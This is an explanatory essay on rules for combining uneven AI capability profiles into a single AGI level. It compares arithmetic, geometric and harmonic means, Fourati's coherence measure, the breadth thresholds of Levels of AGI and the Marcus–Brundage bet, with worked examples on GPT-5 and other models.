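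Developers can also exploit the length of the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, points out that good performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim chooses it. This is a problem for every aggregation rule, but leaving out one ability can raise the level much more under a minimum. The obvious safeguard is for someone other than the developer to set the list before testing begins. Burnell and colleagues call for a partial version of this, in which an independent third party audits both the tasks and the results.

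### Most people would fail

Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, 0.5¹⁰ of people, or about 1 in 1,000, would be above the median on all of them. But people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, the share of people above the median on all ten would be 1 in 11.

The second figure can be explained by treating each of a person's scores as the sum of two equally variable parts, one shared by all ten faculties and one specific to each, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median on everything when the shared part is bigger than each of the ten specific shortfalls. If the parts follow a bell curve, this is the chance that a particular one of 11 independent draws from the same curve is the largest, which is 1 in 11.

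The table gives the share of people who would pass at other standards. Like the figures above, its numbers are illustrations and not measurements of real people.

| Standard on all ten faculties | If unrelated | If every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 60% | 75% |
| 25th percentile | 6% | 31% |
| 50th percentile | 0.1% | 9% |
| 99th percentile | practically nobody | about 1 in 100,000 |

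A typical person's weakest faculty would be at about the 7th percentile in the first case and the 14th in the second. For half of all people to pass a minimum rule, its standard would have to be near those percentiles, far below the median.

The same arithmetic applies to the second of Burnell and colleagues' example profiles, a system above the median on all ten faculties. They describe it as matching the capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people in that half differ from faculty to faculty. A system only just above the median would outperform about 1 in 11 people in the sample on all ten, even with the correlations at 0.5. The description of the third profile holds up better. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty falls short of at most 1% of people on each, so it matches at least 90% of them on all ten.

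Many people think a definition of general intelligence that nearly every human fails must be wrong, since humans are the standard example of it. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued similarly in *Nature* in 2026 that mastery of every cognitive task cannot be a requirement, because no individual has it. As Johnson explains in an article for the university, they instead look for three increasingly demanding kinds of evidence. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They think current language models already meet the first two, and conclude that AGI has arrived.

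Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this conclusion depends on changing the historical meaning of AGI. He also argues that success on individual tasks, many of them well known, is not enough to show general intelligence. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, whose full score few graduates would probably reach.

A minimum rule set at the median excludes most people because it requires reasonable ability at everything. A definition can also exclude most people by requiring something exceptional, as the "Einstein Test" proposed by Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, does. To pass, a system with only the knowledge available in 1911 would have to be able to derive general relativity, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

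Defenders of demanding definitions reply that a civilisation's achievements need abilities most individuals lack. Most people could not discover a law of physics or design a computer chip, and an AI that only matched an ordinary adult might not bring about the changes that made AGI seem so important. This is a fair point, but it supports requiring exceptional ability in some areas more than requiring high ability in all of them. Einstein did not need to be above average at ten different things. Civilisations achieve so much partly because specialists can be mediocre at most things and rely on each other, so that one person's strengths compensate for another's weaknesses.

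A better reason to expect a higher minimum from AI than from a person is that copies of a model share its weaknesses. A forgetful scientist can hire an organised assistant, but a thousand copies of a model that cannot store new memories will all lack that ability. Combining different models helps only if their weaknesses differ, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 shared this one. People could cover the gap, but the system would then still depend on them.

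Legg avoids some of this dispute by using two terms, as The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Whether most people would meet the minimal standard themselves depends on how strictly a tester applies it. If 90% of people can do each of ten unrelated tasks, only 35% can do all ten, and with 50 tasks the share falls to about 1 in 200. For most people to pass a long list of tasks, the tester would have to allow a few failures.

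## Generalised means: partial compensation

Allowing a few failures is one way to soften the minimum rule. Another is to keep every score in the calculation but let strengths offset weaknesses only in part. The usual tool for this is the generalised mean:

Mₚ = (w₁a₁ᵖ + w₂a₂ᵖ + … + wₙaₙᵖ)^(1/p)

A generalised mean raises each domain score to the power p, takes the weighted mean of the results, then raises that mean to the power 1/p. When p = 1, this is the ordinary mean. When p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and takes the reciprocal of the result. The formula is undefined at p = 0, because it uses 1/p, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. With n equal weights, that is the nth root of the scores multiplied together. As p falls without limit, the term for the lowest score outgrows all the others and the result approaches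 the minimum. For equally weighted scores of 100 and 25, the ordinary mean is 62.5, the geometric mean is 50, the harmonic mean is 40 and the minimum is 25.

The setting p controls how many points in one domain make up for a point lost in another. If a system scores 90 for knowledge and 30 for speed, with equal weights, one more point of speed raises the overall score by as much as about (90/30)^(1−p) more points of knowledge. This is one point under the ordinary mean, three under the geometric mean and nine under the harmonic mean.

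*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) calls every rule in this family with a finite p below 1 "partially compensatory", because a strength can still offset a weakness, but each further drop in the weak score takes a larger gain elsewhere to offset. It includes the geometric mean in this group and gives the United Nations' Human Development Index as an example. These rules are less lenient when the weak score is very low. A system with nine scores of 100 and one of 10 gets 91 from the ordinary mean, 79 from the geometric and 53 from the harmonic. If the weak score is 0, the ordinary mean falls only to 90, while the other two fall to 0.

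That sudden drop matters a great deal for GPT-5, which scored 0 for memory storage. The table illustrates what happens to its published profile when one domain improves and the others stay the same.

| Rule | As published | Vision 40 → 70 | Storage 0 → 30 | Storage 0 → 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (p = 1) | 57 | 60 | 60 | 63 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 0 | 54 | 58 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 | 49 | 53 |
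| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The arithmetic mean rises by 3 points whether vision or memory improves. Under the other rules, the improvement in vision has no effect on the score. The improvement in memory raises it a lot, but nearly all of the gain comes from storage no longer being zero. The first 30 points of storage add 54 to the geometric mean, and the next 30 add only 4. A storage score of just 10 would raise the geometric mean from 0 to 49.

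### Averaging over the exponents

Fares Fourati, a researcher at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, proposes a way to avoid picking one value of p. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, he rejects the ordinary mean as too lenient and the minimum as impractical for tracking progress. He calls the geometric mean a "sweet spot" between the two, then goes a step further and averages the whole curve from the harmonic mean to the ordinary mean:

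C = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, for p from −1 to 1

He calls the result the area under the curve and treats a high value as a sign of "coherence", meaning adequate ability in all domains. A system with the same score in every domain has a flat curve, so C equals that score.

| | Mean | Geometric mean, as published | Harmonic mean | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

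The mean for GPT-5 is 58 because Fourati used an earlier version of the profile, with 50 for working memory instead of 40. The component scores in his appendix add up to 40. On his measure, GPT-5 is still far ahead of GPT-4, but it is about a quarter of the way to AGI, compared with over halfway on the mean.

Averaging over p replaces the choice of one exponent with the choice of a range, and the range matters just as much. In an illustrative recalculation with Fourati's profile of GPT-5, averaging from 0 to 1 gives a score of 46, and averaging from −2 to 1 gives 16. Because the profile contains a zero, the generalised mean is almost zero for most negative values of p, so extending the range downwards adds little to the total but divides it by a larger number. Fourati stops at −1 because, he argues, lower values are too punishing to register progress, and the harmonic mean (p = −1) already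 is to a degree. These are reasonable grounds for designing a useful indicator, but they don't show that the resulting score of about 25 is a truer estimate of GPT-5's generality than 46 or 16.

A system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in memory storage would have an AGI Score of 90 and a C of about 38. A system scoring 38 in all ten domains would also have a C of 38. The first system could do a great deal of expert work within one session and the second probably could not, though someone who thinks memory is indispensable may still welcome their equal C values.

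### The number that stands in for zero

The geometric mean of any profile containing a zero is zero, but the published figure for GPT-5 is 16 because Fourati replaces every score below a small floor with the floor itself. Without the floor, a zero would make the formula collapse or divide by zero when p is at or below 0. He sets the floor at 10⁻⁶, on a scale where a perfect score is 1, and describes this as small enough not to affect the scores.

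That is true of the scores themselves but not of their geometric mean, because the tenth root of a tiny number isn't tiny. For 10⁻⁶ it is about 0.25, which the other nine scores bring down to 0.157, published as 16 out of 100. The table shows both summaries for Fourati's GPT-5 profile, recalculated with other floors, in points out of 100. Using the current profile lowers each figure by at most one point.

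| Floor, in points out of 100 | Geometric mean | C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| One millionth | 10 | 23 |
| One ten-thousandth (Fourati's) | 16 | 24 |
| One hundredth | 25 | 26 |
| One | 39 | 36 |

The second row shows the result if he had applied his constant to scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. Nobody could measure the difference between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a point of memory, but it changes the geometric mean by 6 points. The paper's text describes the geometric mean as near zero for both models, which is a better account of GPT-5's profile than the 16 in its table. C is much steadier, changing by only 4 points between no floor and a floor of a hundredth, so the headline result of 24 depends little on this choice.

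Replacing a zero with a small positive floor raises a geometric mean less when there are fewer components. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI, offers a geometric mean of three measures as an alternative to the ordinary mean. It gives the worst organisation on a measure a zero, then replaces the zero with 10⁻⁹. The cube root of 10⁻⁹ is a thousandth, so an organisation with one zero gets at most 0.1 out of 100. Replacing the zero in GPT-5's ten-domain profile with the same floor would give a geometric mean of about 8.

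The more basic problem is that a rule that treats zero as disqualifying needs a scale on which zero means none of the ability. GPT-5's zero for storage comes close to that, but Hendrycks and colleagues often give a zero for a result that is merely below the human median.

### Seventeen benchmarks

Fourati also tried his measure on ordinary benchmarks, using 17 published scores for each of four models from 2025. The benchmarks cover areas including mathematics, science, coding, images, factual knowledge and long documents. No score is zero, so the floor is not needed. He reports a value of C only for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 67. The other figures below are illustrative calculations from the scores he lists.

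| Model | Mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 61.0 | 23.4 | 67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 10.8 | 1.0 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 16.8 | 1.6 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 33 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on 16 of the 17 tests and comes first under every rule. GPT-5.1 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 tests and has the higher mean, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ahead under all the stricter rules.

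The reversal in the geometric mean comes from one test, ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures whether a model understands what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2. Without this test, GPT-5.1 would lead by about 46 to 43. Whether the reversal is meaningful depends on how much reading a screen matters. It matters a lot for an AI that operates a computer by looking at the display, and the ordinary mean would have hidden GPT-5.1's weakness at it.

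The harmonic mean depends even more on single results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.5% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems. A score of 1.5% would have raised its harmonic mean from 6.7 to about 14. The same model scored 88% on AIME 2025, another mathematics competition. Both tests measure mathematical ability, and the low score mostly shows that Apex is harder. A rule that penalises low scores therefore also penalises a system for taking hard tests, unless the tests are first put on a comparable scale.

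Lowering p changes the permitted trade-offs but cannot provide that common scale. It also cannot show that the total supports a claim about general ability, which *When benchmark inferences do not compose* treats as a further, separate question. Fourati similarly concedes that no percentage can reflect progress toward AGI unless the tests cover all the essential abilities, and he lists continual learning and long-term memory among the gaps.

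### Agreement with outside tests

Fourati argues that the stricter score is also more accurate because it is closer to results on two difficult reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which is much closer to the stricter score of 24 than to the mean of 58. For GPT-4, he cites a result of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which is close to the stricter score of 7 and far from the mean of 27.

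The match with ARC-AGI-2 did not last. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 show GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. No one has published ten-domain profiles for these models, so their C scores are unknown. But a system that still had a zero for memory storage could not score above about 38 on C, whatever its ARC-AGI-2 score. ARC-AGI-2 hardly tests memory between sessions, hearing or speed, so there was little reason to expect the two scores to move together.

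The answer also depends on which outside test is chosen. In July 2026 ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games. Someone could have cited the first result to support a combined score near 90, or the second to support one near 10.

The match with BIG-Bench Extra Hard has a different flaw. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) summarises results on 23 reasoning tasks with a harmonic mean, to penalise models that do well on only some of them. The 6% is therefore already a strict average. The ordinary average over all the questions was 22.3%, which is closer to GPT-4's mean of 27 than to its C of 7. The tested model was also the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, not the GPT-4 of 2023. The match comes mostly from applying a similar rule to another set of scores, so it gives little outside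 support for a strict rule.

Kazemi and colleagues also had zero scores, so they added 1 to every accuracy before taking the harmonic mean. GPT-4o scored zero on two tasks, which account for more than half of its sum of reciprocals. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 would have lowered its result from 6 to about 1.

Their results contain a clearer example of a changed ranking than Fourati's. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had an ordinary average of 34.9%, compared with 23.9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. But its harmonic mean was lower, at 6.8 compared with 9.8, because it scored zero on two tasks and close to zero on others. Kazemi and colleagues attribute most scores below random guessing to models that ran out of room for their answer and began to produce nonsense. This is a real problem for users, but it's a doubtful measure of how well a model can reason.

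### Compensation inside a domain

Each domain score combines several tests, so the same choice of p also arises within domains. Fourati keeps the published domain scores for his main result, so strengths can fully offset weaknesses within a domain but only partly between domains. In an appendix, he tries the geometric mean within domains as well.

GPT-5's reasoning score varies widely with the choice of mean and weights. It earned full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, half marks for induction and none for adapting to unannounced rule changes. With the published weights, the arithmetic mean is 70 and the geometric mean is 19. Equal weights lower the geometric mean to about 5 because they double the failed test's share from 10% to 20%. Both geometric means again depend on the floor of 10⁻⁶ and would be 0 without it.

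Other domains fall further in Fourati's calculation with the published weights, where hearing drops from 60 to 1.4, vision from 40 to 1.1 and speed from 30 to almost nothing. Only knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing stay high. With no floor, the other seven domains would be zero. He concludes that even 24 is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence.

Grouping tests into domains affects the total when p differs between levels, as it does in C. Moving a failed test from a shared domain into a domain of its own can then turn a small deduction into a near-total failure. If a tester instead uses the same p throughout and multiplies each test's weight by its domain's weight, combining the domain scores gives the same total as combining the test scores directly. This is true of the ordinary mean and the minimum, for example.

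Full compensation within a domain is easy to defend when the tests all measure the same ability, because averaging them reduces measurement error. Two sets of Raven's matrices, one in words and one in pictures, plausibly meet this condition. Transcribing speech and keeping a beat both belong to hearing, but they are hard to treat as one ability. A tester who doesn't want skill in mathematics to make up for deafness should also explain why good transcription can make up for having no sense of rhythm.

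### A scale without zeros

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, avoid the floor by building a scale that never reaches zero. To estimate how suitable an AI system is for a particular kind of work, they infer its abilities from benchmark questions that they have graded for how much each question demands of each ability. They also asked 410 employees to design a "robot helper" for the most important activities in their jobs by choosing five abilities and dividing 100 points among them. The points become the weights in a generalised mean of the system's abilities.

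They use the geometric mean throughout because of how the scale works. Question difficulty runs from level 0, where the ability isn't needed, to level 5, and they treat each step up as multiplying the difficulty by about 2.7. They measure a system's ability in the same units, where it can be very small but never zero. Taking the geometric mean of these values is the same as taking the ordinary mean of the levels.

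For instance, one system may be at level 3 in both of two abilities and another at levels 1 and 5. The geometric mean of the multiplied values is about 20 for both systems, while the ordinary mean is about 20 for the even system and 76 for the uneven one. So the geometric mean, which is strict with percentages, gives even and uneven systems the same score when their levels have the same average. How strict a given value of p is therefore depends on the scale it is applied to.

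Prunty and colleagues use a stricter rule at an earlier stage, to model whether a system will answer one benchmark question correctly. Their formula amounts to a harmonic mean of the system's abilities, each divided by what the question demands. They chose it using simulations of 20 artificial systems with known abilities. The correlation between true and estimated abilities averaged 0.84 under the harmonic rule, compared with 0.79 when strengths could fully offset weaknesses. But the simulated systems always followed the rule being tested, so the results show which rule makes abilities easier to estimate, not whether real AI systems fail as the harmonic rule predicts.

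Prunty and colleagues call p a "decision-stage assumption" when it is used to calculate the final score. They recommend a low value for work that needs competence at everything important and a high value for work where a single strength is enough. By that reasoning, a buyer can choose p to suit each job, but an AGI level isn't tied to a particular job that could guide the choice.

### The Human Development Index

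The best-known precedent for changing p comes from economics. The Human Development Index combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income. Until 2010 it used an ordinary mean, so a high income could fully make up for poor health. That year the United Nations switched to a geometric mean so that a high income could only partly make up for poor health.

The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula had troubling trade-offs of its own. Under a geometric mean with equal weights, a 1% fall in one component cancels a 1% rise in another. In a very poor country the income component is low, so 1% of it is little money. Slight economic growth could therefore offset a fall in life expectancy, and the index put a far lower value on an extra year of life in poor countries than in rich ones. Jeni Klugman, who had led the UN's 2010 report, and her co-authors replied that the index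 measures people's capabilities rather than their welfare, so nobody should read its trade-offs as prices.

That is a fair defence of an index that only describes countries. It works less well for a score that developers may try to raise, or that a government may use to decide when obligations begin, because people will then act on the trade-offs.

Ravallion's objection applies quite directly to AI. Suppose a system has GPT-5's scores for knowledge and speed, 90 and 30, and some ability in every other domain. If it passes two more of the ten speed tests, such as reacting to a signal and drawing circles with a mouse, its speed score rises to 50. Under the ordinary mean, it could then lose 20 points of knowledge and still have its original overall score. Under the geometric mean it could lose 36, and under the harmonic mean 49. The geometric and harmonic means give more value to gains in speed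 because the system is bad at it, whether or not speed matters much for general intelligence. A lower p therefore makes it more important to leave minor abilities off the list, or to give them very little weight.

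## Breadth thresholds: a set standard on most tasks

Another way to get one level from an uneven profile is to count the tasks on which a system meets a set standard. A tester awards the level if the share of tasks is high enough. The best-known scheme of this kind is Levels of AGI, from Google DeepMind. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) rate systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance). They first posted the scheme in 2023 and revised it in September 2025.

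| Level | Standard on each task | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | spelling and grammar checkers |
| 4 Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
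| 5 Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

A narrow system meets the standard on a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system meets it on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, so they rated the systems "Emerging AGI" overall. They think the next level, "Competent AGI", best matches many earlier definitions of AGI.

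From Competent upwards, the reference group for each task is adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a tester would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. This makes the scheme more demanding than it looks, because a typical accountant is near the median for accountants but much worse than typical programmers at programming or typical translators at translation. If the list of tasks covers many occupations, nobody alive would count as Competent on most of it, and the level would be closer to the combined skills of a company's staff than to those of an ordinary adult.

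### One position in the ranking

The scheme has two settings: a depth threshold d for each level, and a breadth threshold q, the share of tasks on which a system must reach that depth. For n tasks, the share that a system passes at depth d is

B(d) = (number of tasks on which the system reaches d) / n

and the system's level is the highest one for which B(d) is at least q.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to rank the system's scores from highest to lowest and find the k-th, where k is the breadth threshold q times the number of tasks n, rounded up if necessary. The system earns a level exactly when its k-th highest score meets that level's standard. With ten tasks and a breadth threshold of 90%, only the ninth-highest score matters. At 100%, only the lowest score matters, so the rule becomes the minimum rule. If "most" means more than half, the rule uses the sixth-highest of ten scores,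 or the median when the number of tasks is odd.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies the rule at 100%. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and gives each family its own threshold at each level. To reach a level, a system must clear the threshold in every family. Its score for a family is its worst result across that family's sets of tests.

Counting has a practical advantage over averaging because a tester needs to know only whether a system passed each task. One task can therefore have a standard in seconds and another in exam marks. A zero counts as a fail and needs no special treatment, unlike in a geometric mean.

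### How many tasks are "most"?

Morris also led the 2026 paper on jaggedness, which treats each level as a floor. The wording of the original scheme is less clear. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues describe the levels in terms of "the minimum performance over most tasks", which allows some failures. But when they discuss testing, they write that to show a system is not an AGI at some level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. Read strictly, this means a single such task would be enough, so a model that could not reliably pick out the steaming mugs in a photograph would fail, whatever else it could do.

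They write that a system that passes most of a suitable benchmark, including new tasks added by the testers, "can be assumed" to have reached the level for practical purposes. They call the exact percentage required an open research question. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, because imperfect generality can still have a big impact and people are inconsistent too.

Some of this makes sense as a point about evidence. Nobody can list every task, so testing can prove that a system fails at some task but not that it can do them all. A system that passes 300 randomly chosen tasks in a row could still be failing about 1% of all tasks. On this reading, the standard is close to 100%, and passing a benchmark is only a practical substitute for meeting it. But a bare majority is a very weak substitute for such a high share, because a system that fails 45% of a benchmark has frequent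 failures that testing has already found.

GPT-5's profile shows how far these readings diverge. The grid below illustrates this using scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published. Those scores are not human percentiles, so the grid cannot give GPT-5 an official level.

| Standard in each domain | Domains that meet it | At least half | More than half | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
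| 30 | 9 of 10 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 40 | 8 of 10 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 50 | 5 of 10 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 60 | 5 of 10 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 70 | 4 of 10 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The highest standard GPT-5 can meet is 60 if it must meet it in five of the ten domains, 40 if in six, 30 if in nine and 0 if in all ten. Requiring a majority of domains instead of half adds only one domain but lowers the result by 20 points.

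The case for allowing some failures is strong. The next table, also illustrative, shows how often people and a fairly good system would be above the median for all adults in enough of ten domains to pass. The last column uses the same system and measurement error as the earlier test of the minimum rule.

| Domains that must be above the median | People, if abilities are unrelated | People, if every pair correlates at 0.5 | System truly at the 55th percentile |
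|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 38% | 45% | 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 27% | 80% |
| 9 of 10 | 1% | 18% | 51% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 18% |

When abilities are correlated, allowing one failure doubles the share of people who pass and nearly triples the chance that the system gets the correct result. But it also means that a system with no ability in one domain can pass.

### What a count of passes leaves out

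A breadth threshold ignores how badly a system fails the tasks it fails, and how far it exceeds the standard on the rest. Suppose a system must reach the 50th percentile on more than half of ten tasks. One system is at the 50th percentile on six tasks and at the 0th on the other four. Another is at the 99th percentile on five tasks and the 49th on the other five. The first passes and the second fails, even though the second has the higher average (74 against 30) and the higher minimum (49 against 0). A breadth threshold can therefore favor a different system than both the average rule and the minimum rule do, so it is not simply a compromise between them.

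A breadth threshold also gives developers a reason to favor improvements that bring another domain up to the standard. If the standard is 50 in more than half of the domains, GPT-5 is one domain short. It would meet the standard with ten more points in any one of vision, working memory or memory retrieval. Raising its memory storage from 0 to 49 would not change the result, although it would probably be the more important advance.

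Performance can also be uneven within a single task. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues estimated that the image generator DALL-E 2 was Expert because its images were better than most people can draw. They ruled out Exceptional because it made mistakes such as drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers. To give it a single rating, they had to decide how much these mistakes should count against the overall quality of its images.

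### Counting by number, time or value

"Most tasks" means little until someone specifies the tasks and how to count them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" intelligence has no precise meaning because there is no canonical distribution of tasks and no agreed way to combine abilities. That seems right in theory, but a list of tasks agreed in advance can still be a useful convention.

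*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a more practical objection to Levels of AGI: testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues accept that the set would grow, and want a "living benchmark" with an agreed process for adding tasks. Testers would not need to run every task, though, because they can estimate the share a system passes from a random sample. If a system passes 70 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, its true share is almost certainly above half. If its true share is 90%, a sample of 100 will usually give a result within about 6 points of that. But random sampling requires a defined pool of tasks, which brings back the first objection.

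"Many" is an even weaker standard than "most", because a system could outperform people at hundreds of tasks and still fail at thousands. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It compares the claim with several families of definitions. Only a definition based on task performance supported it, and a scheme of capability levels did not.

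Counting tasks by number also gives a trivial task the same weight as an important one. An alternative is to weight tasks by the time people spend on them or by their economic value. Suppose a consultant's job consists of five tasks, and a system meets the standard on four of them. Those four take 22 of the 40 hours in the week and bring in 35% of the fees. The system can do 80% of the job by number of tasks, 55% by working time and 35% by value, so it passes a "most" rule on the first two measures and fails on the third.

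OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a breadth threshold based on economic value, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify which humans the systems must outperform or how much work counts as "most". It also leaves unclear whether physical work counts, which alone could determine whether a system qualifies. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that physical work did not count. They matched the charter's standard to their Exceptional level, two levels above the one they think fits most definitions of AGI.

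"Levels of AGI" approves of how OpenAI's charter focuses on what a system can do, and accepts economic value as a possible yardstick. But it notes that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price, and that law or custom may prevent a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. It would therefore count a system's potential to do the work, whether or not anyone has used the system for it.

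Another drawback of economic weights is that AI can change them. If the system in the example makes its four tasks 80% cheaper, and people buy no more of them, their share of the consultant's fees falls from 35% to about 10%. The system is then further from doing "most economically valuable work" because it made some of that work cheaper. A rule that uses value should therefore use prices from a fixed date. OpenAI itself seems to have become less attached to the term AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the term has a smaller place in the principles OpenAI published in 2026.

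*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a regular survey of forecasts, defines AGI more exactly. To qualify, a commercially available system must be able to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The benchmark is human performance in 2025, and the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

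This puts a breadth threshold inside a minimum rule, so the result depends on how a system's failures are spread across occupations. If there were 100 occupations with ten tasks each, a system that failed only two of the 1,000 tasks would not qualify if both belonged to bookkeeping, because it would cover only 80% of that occupation. A system that failed one task in every occupation, 100 in all, would qualify. This rule makes sense if the aim is to know whether AI could largely take over each job, but it's a strange way to compare the two systems' general ability, since the first can do 98 more tasks than the second.

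### Eight tasks out of ten

A much shorter list comes from a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, who is sceptical of current AI, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI manages eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it doesn't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

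Here the breadth threshold is a clear 80%, but the depth threshold changes from task to task. Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to be capable of four of the tasks and human experts of two, while the other four are at the limits of the most proficient people. In the order of their list, the groups appear to be:

| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game |
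| Experts | write sound legal briefs; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient | write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A system that did everything in the first two groups would score six and fail, because it would also need at least two tasks from the hardest group, which very few people could manage. A system could pass without being able to follow a film or learn a new game, as long as it did the other eight tasks. A pass would be impressive, but the rule lets a system make up for missing ordinary abilities with exceptional ones. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had raised a related doubt about Marcus's earlier list of five tasks. They thought that failing some of them might show that a system was not an AGI, but that passing them all might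 not show that it was.

The bet also requires a single system rather than ten completely separate ones. A developer may adapt the system to each task with modest resources, with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort as a guide. Every breadth threshold needs a rule like this, because otherwise a developer could pool ten narrow systems and claim their combined breadth.

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had named a definition or a test.

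It examines only those two statements, both of which followed the release of GPT-6 Astra. It also points out that the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI disclosed within days came from a stronger internal model. GPT-6 Astra only formalised and verified the proof, so crediting it with the discovery would overstate its breadth.

In a post that month, quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is at least a candidate for the discovery task, but the bet's judges would have to decide whether it involved "little or no" human help.

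### Breadth as the scale

Levels of AGI has five grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call it a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees. They propose five grades of generality for AI agents (systems that act towards goals with limited supervision), plus a zero for a system that can't do a task in any domain.

| Grade | What the agent can do | Their example |
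|---|---|---|
| G.1 | one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | none |
| G.5 | every human cognitive task in every domain | none |

*Defining AI Agents* contrasts the performance thresholds that separate grades in Levels of AGI with the number and variety of tasks that separate them in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme. On the grid for GPT-5, a tester using Levels of AGI would look for the highest standard the system meets across a fixed breadth of tasks, while a tester using Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme would count the domains in which it meets a fixed standard, something like "mastery" or successful operation.

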